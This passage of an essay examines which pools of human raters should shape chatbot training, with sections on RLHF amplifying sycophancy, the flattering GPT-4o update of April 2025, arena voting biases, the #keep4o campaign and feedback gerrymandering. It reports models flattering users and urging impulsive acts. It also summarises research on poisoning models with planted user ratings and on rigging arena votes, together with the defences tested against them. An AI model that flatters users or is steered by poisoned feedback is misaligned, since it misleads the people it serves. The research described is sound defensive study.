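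Hired raters may also fail the theorem's condition of independence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions, such as long spells of labelling disturbing material, may change which answers they reward, and may all shift in the same direction. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on it yet. But correlation reduces the value of extra raters whatever its cause. If any two raters' verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, then by a standard formula 40 raters are worth about eight independent ones, 101 about nine, and a million about ten. The verdicts of forty contractors who share instructions and a chat room may well be more correlated than that, but users share a culture too, and adding more than a few dozen of them helps very little.

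### How training enlarges a small bias

The direction in which a pool leans matters more than its size, because training can turn a slight lean into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which the developer rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer $y$ the probability

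$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for drift is weaker, so it measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it half the time. If 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them, agreement scores about 0.2 higher. The trained model then agrees 55% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 88% when it is 10. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction instead, training with $\beta$ at 10 would have cut agreement to 12%.

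The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time against nine of them, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The average gap in scores then slightly favours correction. A pool that slightly prefers flattery can therefore still train an honest model, if some honest answers win by a wide margin.

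Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the rest. Extra training pressure would therefore do harm only on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which prompts those are.

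### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company misled by its users' approval is a update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

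OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions lost some helpfulness in a similar way when another reward diluted the original ones. But OpenAI did not publish the weights it used or test how much each change contributed, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

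Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

The company also had experienced model designers talk to the new version, a practice it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it. The company had to choose between the testers' concerns and the good results from tests and users, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

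The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the behaviour was unacceptable. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, OpenAI had 500 million weekly users.

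The episode favours curated judgment to some extent. A few experienced people sensed a fault that didn't show up in the combined ratings of many users, and OpenAI now says that launching was "the wrong call". But their sense of it was vague, and OpenAI doesn't say that any of them identified the problem as sycophancy. It also doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how reliable their unease was. Telling testers what fault to look for might have helped more than finding better testers, since they could then have searched for it deliberately.

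Users also helped expose the fault once the model was public, although OpenAI doesn't say how much it learned from thumbs ratings, written complaints or patterns of use. Users can approve a model's individual replies and still object to the model. They may enjoy a compliment at first but find it irritating by the tenth time, and a person who enjoys praise for their own plan may be alarmed to see a friend praised for a reckless one. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

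OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates. Under these rules, user approval is no longer enough to get a model released if the testers object. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give direct feedback before a launch. This would let it hear some complaints earlier, though only from people keen enough to volunteer.

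### Whether people prefer flattery

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so experiments give better evidence about what users reward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The reply either took the participant's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the person's actions.

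Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. But the flattery also made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

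Each participant saw only one kind of reply, as a chatbot user normally does, so their ratings are closer to a thumbs-up than to a choice between two answers. Someone who saw both replies side by side might spot the flattery more easily. Cheng and colleagues also tested only clear approval and disapproval, because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their results therefore don't show whether people would prefer flattery to tactful criticism.

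The forum's users are also a crowd, and this study used their judgments as its standard of good judgment. They could recognize when a stranger was at fault, but participants put in the stranger's position preferred to hear that they had done nothing wrong. As Madison would have expected, ordinary people may judge other people's disputes fairly well but their own poorly. If so, a developer could improve mass feedback by asking users to rate other people's conversations.

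Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but Cheng's results suggest that separating the two roles may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. On a seven-point scale, flattery raised the quality ratings people gave by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined being in a dispute, and by 0.46 points when they discussed their own conflicts in live conversations. The comparison is rough because the live conversations were longer and differed in other ways, but people who only imagined being the user rewarded flattery at least as much as real users did. Anthropic similarly asked its crowdworkers to choose answers as if they had written the request themselves.

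Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used existing data to compare the choices of three pools of raters. The first was Anthropic's crowdworkers. The second was visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where people enter a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models. The third was annotators in five countries who contributed to Community Alignment, a dataset about differences in values.

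The researchers had an AI model grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. A positive number means raters chose the more validating answer more often.

| Kind of claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Annotators in five countries |
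|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | –2.3% |

Much of the preference for validating answers is harmless, since a good answer should confirm a true claim. Invalid moral claims are a better test because the user needed correction. On those claims, arena voters strongly preferred the more validating answer, the crowdworkers slightly preferred it, and the five-country annotators slightly preferred the less validating one. When claims were more consequential, the arena voters' preference for validation grew from 7.8% to 16.3%, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

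This is some of the best evidence that paid raters resist flattery better than volunteers when it matters. But the pools judged different conversations with different models and followed different instructions, so the gap may not be due to the raters themselves. The grader may also have misjudged some claims, although it matched the majority human label on about 92% of the items checked. None of the three pools was a screened and closely instructed team like OpenAI's, so the study doesn't show whether such a team would share the preference.

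Raters may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. After learning to follow instructions from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points, came when OLMo 3, one of the models, was trained further on answers that a computer could check.

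So a developer who replaced all its raters might still end up with a sycophantic model, because it had already learned to agree from the example answers. But the finding doesn't rule out mass user feedback as a cause of sycophancy. The three models weren't trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of users, and a biased reward can amplify flattery that a model already shows some of the time.

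### Polish and accuracy in the voting arenas

Voters in an arena can also reward an answer for looking good. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes in French from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The study recorded the formatting, length and vocabulary of both answers at the time of each vote, and controlled for which models wrote them.

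After the researchers adjusted for other features, one standard deviation more bold text, a typical difference between two answers, was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal answers, that means winning about 53% of the time instead of 50%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. These advantages are small, but they add up over many votes. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. One model that uses a lot of formatting, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48 places.

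The link with bold text was much weaker in longer conversations. In an analysis that included only formatting features, it fell from 30% higher odds when users voted after one message to 7% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

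Bold text can also help a reader find the main point, and better models may organise their answers better. If voters had been rewarding empty polish, the adjusted ranking should have matched independent tests of ability more closely than the raw one, but the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of model capabilities, and the fully adjusted one 0.64. The difference is within the margin of error, but it doesn't support the idea that the voters had been fooled. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that an arena should publish both rankings.

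*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offered a better chance to observe cases where the better-presented analysis was not the more accurate one. On its website, people submit their own data and choose between two complete analyses by AI agents. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. Reports with more charts and tables were more likely to win, even after the researchers adjusted for the models involved and other features of the reports.

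Three AI models then judged 500 of the same pairs. In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better charts while the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the AI judges did so in 68–78%. In one pair, the user preferred a report with strong charts on how long people survive. Two of the AI judges preferred the other report, partly because it avoided the common statistical mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the groups were the same.

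If users choose the more correct report only 40.5% of the time in such conflicts, Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 101 users about a 3% chance of choosing it. But with only 37 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so users may be no worse than a coin toss. The AI judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, and no statistician checked their verdicts. Their high score mainly shows that they chose the reports they had already called correct.

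Expert voters seem to separate models that other voters rate about equally. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of December 2025 data, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general ranking and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. In Arena Expert, a ranking based on the hardest prompts from expert users, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. On the usual scale for such ratings, the higher-rated model wins 51% of the time with a 5-point gap and 65% with a 105-point gap. LMArena had already adjusted both rankings for style, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain the change.

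But Arena Expert changes the prompts as well as the voters. Two models may answer easy questions equally well but differ so much on hard ones that anyone could tell them apart. Other results in the same analysis suggest that the prompts account for part of the difference between the rankings. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points in the expert ranking, and the others had a median loss of 9, as one would expect if the questions were harder. To find out what the experts contribute, LMArena would have to show the same answers to both groups.

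Prompts matter in the general ranking too. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 LMArena votes from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of arbitrary choice. If they are right, the votes are mostly harmless, since random choices cancel out in a large sample and only make the models look more alike. But if most voters preferred the warmer reply, their votes would add up and favour friendliness in a ranking that people read as a measure of ability. Jung and colleagues don't test which happened. Organised vote rigging is a separate problem that even careful, independent voters can't prevent.

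### Telling taste from error

Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a right answer, and disagreement between experts and the public doesn't prove there is one. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared expert and lay judgments of literary prose. Experts preferred human writing to a prompted AI model's writing 82.7% of the time, and lay judges 44.0% of the time. After the model was further trained on high-quality books, 62.2% of expert judgments and 68.9% of lay ones favoured the AI's writing. The experts were more demanding about the prompted model's prose, and they often praised or criticised the same features. This agreement is evidence of a shared standard, but a reader who enjoyed prose the experts disliked hasn't made a mistake.

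Flattery is different because people who choose it often want something else. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), truthfulness is one of the traits people mention most often when asked what they want from AI. Someone who wants the truth but rewards a pleasing falsehood has made an error by their own standard. A developer could look for such errors by showing raters what was wrong with the answer they chose and asking them to choose again. Raters who switch had made a mistake, while those who don't may just like the answer. The explanation would need to be neutral, or raters might switch only to please the researcher.

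For factual questions, developers can plant a known error, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did when they tested users' comments. They could write a correct answer and a wrong one, then present each in the more attractive style in turn. If a pool chooses the correct answer 80% of the time when it has the more attractive style but 40% of the time when it has the plainer one, its raters are letting style override accuracy. The smaller the drop, the better the pool resists popular error. To compare pools fairly, developers would have to assign the same pairs at random to trained raters, experts and users, with the same instructions.

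Zilinskas and colleagues propose a simpler experiment in which an arena randomly changes an answer's formatting while keeping its words the same. This would show whether bold text itself wins votes, but not whether those votes are mistakes, because readers may understand a well-formatted answer better. A short comprehension test after the vote could settle that. If bold text won votes but readers learned no more from it, the preference would be a matter of taste at best, and a developer would have little reason to count it as evidence of quality.

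Advice about personal conflicts has no answer key, but researchers could track its consequences. They could follow people for some weeks after a conversation and ask whether they had apologised, whether the relationship had recovered, and whether they would now rate the advice the same way. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they can't say how many participants later regretted taking the flattering advice. Later ratings would probably be more accurate than immediate ones, but fewer people would give them, and those whose relationships had ended might blame the other person instead of the chatbot.

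## Which pool resists faction

Madison feared that a few schemers could control a small representative body and that a large one would fall into confusion. Raters who seldom meet mostly avoid this confusion, but an organised group can form in a pool of any size, and its power depends primarily on its share of the ratings.

In a team of 40 raters with equal workloads, three who collude supply 7.5% of the judgments. If a chatbot's users send a million messages and react to one in a thousand, as on Meta's chatbot, they give 1,000 genuine reactions. Another 100 planted reactions would make up about 9% of the total. One persistent person could plant all 100, whereas the three raters would each have to get hired and keep their jobs.

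If a group plants $k$ reactions among $R$ genuine ones, its share is

$$\frac{k}{k+R}.$$

The million messages matter only through their effect on $R$. A bigger product has a bigger $R$, which helps, but the effective size of a crowd is the number of people who respond on the subject at issue. Among the 2.6 million reactions a day that ChatGPT would get at Meta's rate, 100 planted ones would be negligible. But if one message in a million were about a particular cough medicine, users would give only two or three genuine reactions a day to answers about it, and 100 planted ones would make up about 97% of that feedback.

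A developer that has too few judgments about cough medicine can order more from a hired team, but it can't make its users care about the subject.

### Why the majority does not outvote the minority

Madison's remedy for a minority faction is to defeat it by ordinary vote. This works in a legislature because members who oppose a bill know that a vote is coming, and each has one vote. Most chatbot users, by contrast, never see the disputed answer. Those who do may not know that it is wrong, or that tapping a heart icon can influence what the model tells other people. And unless the company checks identities, one person can vote from many accounts.

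Meta gave a label of 0 to replies without a heart, whether they were good or bad, so users' silence doesn't count against bad answers in particular. If two kinds of answer each appear 10,000 times and each earn ten hearts, and a group then adds 20 hearts to one kind, that kind has three times the other's rate of hearts. The users who stayed silent lower both rates in the same proportion, so they don't reduce this ratio.

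### Planted ratings and rigged votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could change what a model tells everyone, using only the prompts and ratings available to any user. They trained small open models on a mixture of ordinary and planted ratings. Given a true and a false statement about something the researchers had invented, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before this training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the method. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have had little reason to suspect anything.

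The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. Even when ordinary ratings outnumbered planted ones by a hundred to one, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the planted ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. If so, the share of planted ratings is the wrong measure for developers to watch, because even a million honest ratings of recipes and emails offer little protection to an answer about the stock market.

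The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about invented things and financial news appeared only when the researchers planted very large amounts of feedback. In one preliminary test, 16% of answers repeated the falsehood when they planted half the data. Insecure code was easier to spread and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than replace something it knows. They used models with about 7 billion parameters and did not test defences, so the study doesn't show that the same method would work on a commercial chatbot.

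Voting sites are vulnerable too. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated rigging using about 1.7 million past votes, without touching the live site. A few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's position. With 20,000, a little over 1% of the total, their best methods raised models by about ten places on average. An arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third. When the researchers also added up to 100,000 honest votes, the rigged model lost only about one place. In these more detailed tests, the model had started 92nd out of 129, so they don't show how hard it would be to rig a model into first place.

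Min and colleagues also tried several defences. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one crude kind of rigging. A statistical test for unusual voting habits caught some subtler kinds, but riggers could often escape it by voting normally part of the time. The researchers then discarded votes against a clear favourite, which reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

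Discarding surprising votes also harms honest voters. An underrated model can rise only by winning contests it was expected to lose, and those wins come from surprising votes. Madison rejected curing faction by giving everyone the same opinions, and a filter that removes unexpected opinions is a mild version of that cure.

Developers could also limit how much any one account contributes, as OpenAI did with customers' prompts for InstructGPT, but someone with many accounts could get around the limit. For factual matters, a developer could bring back a curated pool of experts, but only to check answers that change sharply after training on user feedback.

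### How large developers gain an advantage

A developer can benefit from an arena's rules without anyone casting a dishonest vote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million contests on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

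Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, close to the margins Arena quotes for one model in its reply to the paper. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. This error is modest, since a model with a true lead of 20 points would win 53% of its contests against the others, but it can matter when many models have similar scores.

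Contests also give developers data they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In one experiment, they increased the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

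Arena disputes several of these claims. It estimates that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It also denies favouring anyone, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for and that larger companies submit more because they build more.

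Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open-source. Arena objects to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and puts the figure for open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those that only have downloadable weights. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Both sides have something at stake. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the arena, and Arena needs people to trust its rankings. Arena's argument about private testing is fairly convincing as long as it keeps collecting new votes and people wait for them before drawing conclusions. Its argument about equal access is weaker. A rule that lets everyone submit as many models as they can build gives the most influence to the companies that can build the most,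 much as Madison said that equal freedom leads to unequal property when people have unequal means.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena instead plans to state that everyone may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. If a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, Arena will label the released model's score provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes. This should remove much of the inflation in scores, but it won't correct the unequal supply of data.

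### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some minorities make their demands in public. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who wanted it back protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

Few people posted. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the English-language posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days that month and found 1,482 from 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each. Neither count includes people who complained elsewhere or cancelled their subscriptions without complaining.

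On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement rejected this figure in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had divided by about 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't select the model. The movement demanded continued access, a public release of the model's text-only weights, and a signed apology for what it described as false promises, secret switching between models, and mockery by staff.

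If 800 million is the right total, 0.1% is 800,000 people a day. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that 23,930 people had signed the main petition by October 2026. Most people who preferred GPT-4o therefore seem to have stayed silent, and the campaign may not have represented even them well.

OpenAI retired the model on schedule. 量子位 describes GPT-4o's return in August 2025 as the campaign's only victory, and reports that the campaign's demands have since become more modest. Some supporters now ask only that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights. A separate petition for OpenAI to release them had just 472 signatures. Software developers can still use the model, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end their access in January 2027.

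The campaign may have had more influence on later models. OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to change how they worked and liked the model's warmth. It adds that these users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the models' personality and the options for customising it. This is the company's own account, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to make its models more likeable anyway. Still, it suggests that a small group can affect what everyone else uses even when it doesn't win its main demand.

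Whether the campaign was a faction in Madison's sense depends on what it wanted. Keeping an old model as an option costs OpenAI money but does little harm to other users. Some supporters also had strong reasons. Wu found that, of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 29% mentioned users' rights. The campaign says that some disabled people rely on the model, citing its own survey of 604 people. A developer would be wrong to ignore such reasons just because few people gave them. But GPT-4o had also flattered its users in April 2025. If its supporters' praise made every new model more flattering, users who didn't share their preference would be flattered too. OpenAI reduced this risk by offering settings for warmth and tone, so people can have a friendlier chatbot without imposing one on everyone.

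Madison's remedy worked up to a point, because OpenAI compared a loud group with a count of what people used. But the count wasn't a fair vote, because many users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and from September 2025 ChatGPT sometimes switched sensitive conversations to another model even when users had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI, which wanted to retire the model, had also decided who could choose it and how to count its use.

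### How insiders can capture a curated pool

A developer who replaces its users with a hired team shuts out most outside groups, because nobody can join the team by opening an account. If three raters begin to agree unusually often, the developer can compare their records and question them. It can also limit their influence by having several people judge each item. With one rater per comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT, three colluders out of 40 would decide 7.5% of comparisons. With three randomly chosen raters and a majority vote, they would be the majority on only about 1.1% of comparisons, though the developer would pay for three times as many judgments.

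This does not help if the faction is a majority of the pool. Suppose 60% of the psychiatrists a developer hires belong to one school of thought, and they judge replies differently from the rest, as the three psychiatrists with rival clinical philosophies did. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem, a panel of three chosen at random would side with that school on about 65% of disputed questions, and a panel of 101 on about 98%. When raters disagree about values, adding more of them makes the larger school more likely to win, but gives it no better claim to win.

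Recruitment can create such a majority without anyone planning it, for example if a developer asks its first few experts to recommend colleagues. The number of experts qualified to judge a particular question can also be smaller than the pool suggests. A group of 260 physicians might include only four heart specialists, and two close colleagues among them could settle most of the difficult questions about heart disease.

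A shared employer can sway every rater in the same direction, leaving no majority to outvote its influence. Contractors who want more work have reason to give the answers they think the company prefers, such as a cautious reply that protects it from lawsuits or a charming one that keeps customers paying. An outside group has to work hard to win 7.5% of a team's judgments, but the employer can shift nearly all of them by changing the instructions.

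### Feedback gerrymandering

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that an organiser can change what a model learns just by choosing which rater judges which item, even if every rater is honest.

In their example, Alice and Bob each have time to judge the safety of one chatbot reply. Past judgments suggest that Alice is stricter than Bob about health and less strict about politics. At first, Alice judges a political reply and Bob a health reply. If the organiser swaps their tasks, both replies are more likely to be marked unsafe. For instance, if each rater calls replies unsafe 80% of the time on the subject where they are stricter and 30% of the time on the other, the swap raises the chance of an unsafe verdict from 30% to 80% for both replies. Alice and Bob still do one task each, each reply still gets one judgment, and both raters still say what they think.

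An audit that only counts how much each person contributes would find nothing wrong. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, the swap also satisfies any quota for that group.

The trick depends on people being strict about different things. Let $r_i$ be the number of items that person $i$ must judge, and $k_p$ the number of people who must judge item $p$. Let $m_{ip}$ be 1 if the organiser gives item $p$ to person $i$, and 0 otherwise. The predicted judgment has three parts: the person's general strictness $a_i$, the item's general riskiness $b_p$, and that person's particular reaction to that item, $c_{ip}$. The total over all assignments is

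$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}(a_i+b_p+c_{ip}) = \sum_i r_i a_i + \sum_p k_p b_p + \sum_{i,p} m_{ip}c_{ip}.$$

Because workloads and panel sizes are fixed, the organiser cannot change the sums involving $a_i$ and $b_p$, and so cannot exploit a rater who is strict about everything. The organiser can steer only through the particular reactions $c_{ip}$, which requires knowing who is strict about what.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the choice of who judges which pair of answers can reverse a majority. In the smallest case of their theorem, 27 people each rank three answers, and in each of the three possible pairs, 15 of the 27 prefer one answer to the other. Each person judges one pair, and each pair gets nine judgments. With certain honest rankings, an organiser who knows them all can assign the judges so that every pair goes six to three against the majority's choice. The researchers constructed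 these rankings to make the reversal possible, so real groups may be harder to manipulate.

To see what an organiser could do with real people, the researchers used DICES, a collection of judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. In the first two tests, 104 people had judged all the conversations. The simulated organiser used their judgments of 100 conversations to predict which of another 104 each person would call unsafe. It then assigned each person three of these 104, with three people per conversation and fixed numbers of men and women. The researchers trained a small language model on the real judgments for those assignments, then tested it on new conversations. For comparison, they trained models on six assignments made without using past judgments. Two more tests used a larger version of the collection with 144 people.

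| Test | Change in share of conversations the model marked unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split of the conversations | +63 points | 48 to 77 |
| 104 people, second split | +5 points | 0 to 13 |
| 144 people, 3 judgments each | +9 points | 5 to 13 |
| 144 people, 9 judgments each | +6 points | –3 to 14 |

The same people who produced the 63-point shift produced one of only 5 points when the researchers divided the conversations differently. Whether that smaller shift is statistically significant depends on how one calculates the uncertainty. The test with nine judgments each is also inconclusive. When Liu and colleagues first compared it with only two ordinary assignments, the estimate was –5.5 points, in the wrong direction. A second language model, Mistral-7B, shifted by 37 points on the first split and 2 on the second. So an organiser can sometimes steer a model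 a lot this way, but not reliably.

In another experiment, 48 people had rated how dangerous traffic looked in short videos, and the organiser tried to use the assignments to push the ratings up or down. The trained model's scores were 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with ordinary assignments when the organiser aimed high, and 3.5 points lower when it aimed low. This gap of about 7 points between the two models disappeared when the researchers shuffled which past ratings belonged to which videos, because the organiser no longer knew what each person was strict about.

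The gap also grew with the number of past ratings per person, from 2.3 points with 16 ratings to 7.0 with 288. A stable team of raters builds up long records that help a developer catch collusion, but those records therefore also make the team the easiest kind of pool for the developer to steer.

Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy on the videos. They used a public rule that ignored past ratings for half the assignments and let the organiser make the rest. The gap between the high and low models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a different image model. Everyone did as much work as before. They didn't test this rule on the safety conversations, where they had found the largest shift.

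They also tried requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each of several content groups. This narrowed the gap for the videos but had no clear benefit for the conversations, and it may have made some results worse. Such quotas help only if the groups match the subjects people disagree about, and an outsider may not know those subjects in advance.

A developer could go further and assign every task by lottery, or hide raters' past judgments from whoever schedules the work. A full lottery would make it harder to send medical questions to physicians, though the developer could hold a separate lottery within each specialty. Chance also influences the results somewhat when only three people judge each item. In the test with nine judgments each, models trained on different ordinary assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions on average, so a developer would need more judgments per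 item as well as a fair assignment rule.

Mass feedback needs the same protection. A company that asks users to choose between two answers decides which users see the question, and it may know a lot about their past preferences. Liu and colleagues studied simulated assignments and don't accuse any company of choosing users on that basis. But an outsider who knows that a million people voted, and not how the company chose them, can't rule it out.

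## Representativeness and legitimacy: what each pool costs

If a developer assigned every rating task by lottery, it could no longer steer the results by choosing who judges what, but its users could still ask why those raters should shape everyone's answers. The developer might reply that the raters resemble the users, that the users chose them, or that the users can dismiss them. Any one of these claims can be true of a pool of raters while the others are false.

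In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished descriptive representation from authorization and accountability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, descriptive representation is the resemblance between representatives and the people they stand for, including shared interests and experiences. Authorization is the process by which representatives gain their position, such as an election. Accountability is the people's power to punish representatives who ignore their wishes, usually by voting them out.

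Pitkin also asks whether representatives act in people's interests, which she calls substantive representation. A physician who catches a fatal dose in a chatbot's answer acts in patients' interests, even though those patients didn't choose the physician and don't resemble one. But a physician who decides how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying can't justify the decision in the same way, because patients disagree about what their interests are.

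Pitkin argues that resemblance and accountability are in tension, because people can't be held accountable for being typical as they can for a decision. If a body's claim to speak for the public depends on resembling it, the public has little to hold that body accountable for.

### Should representatives resemble the people?

Madison's opponents thought the proposed House of Representatives would not resemble the people closely enough. It would have 65 members for three million people, or about one for every 46,000. The online profile *Melancton Smith* lists this among the main objections of Smith, a New York merchant and lawyer. In a speech to New York's ratifying convention on 21 June 1788, Smith asked for a House large enough to include people of the "middling class". He expected most seats in the proposed House to go to what he called the natural aristocracy.

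Smith said, in a passage printed in *The New York Debates*, that representatives should "resemble those they represent" and know the people's circumstances and wants. The anonymous essayist Brutus had argued in November 1787 that a true representation of the American people must be like them. Both were Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution as drafted.

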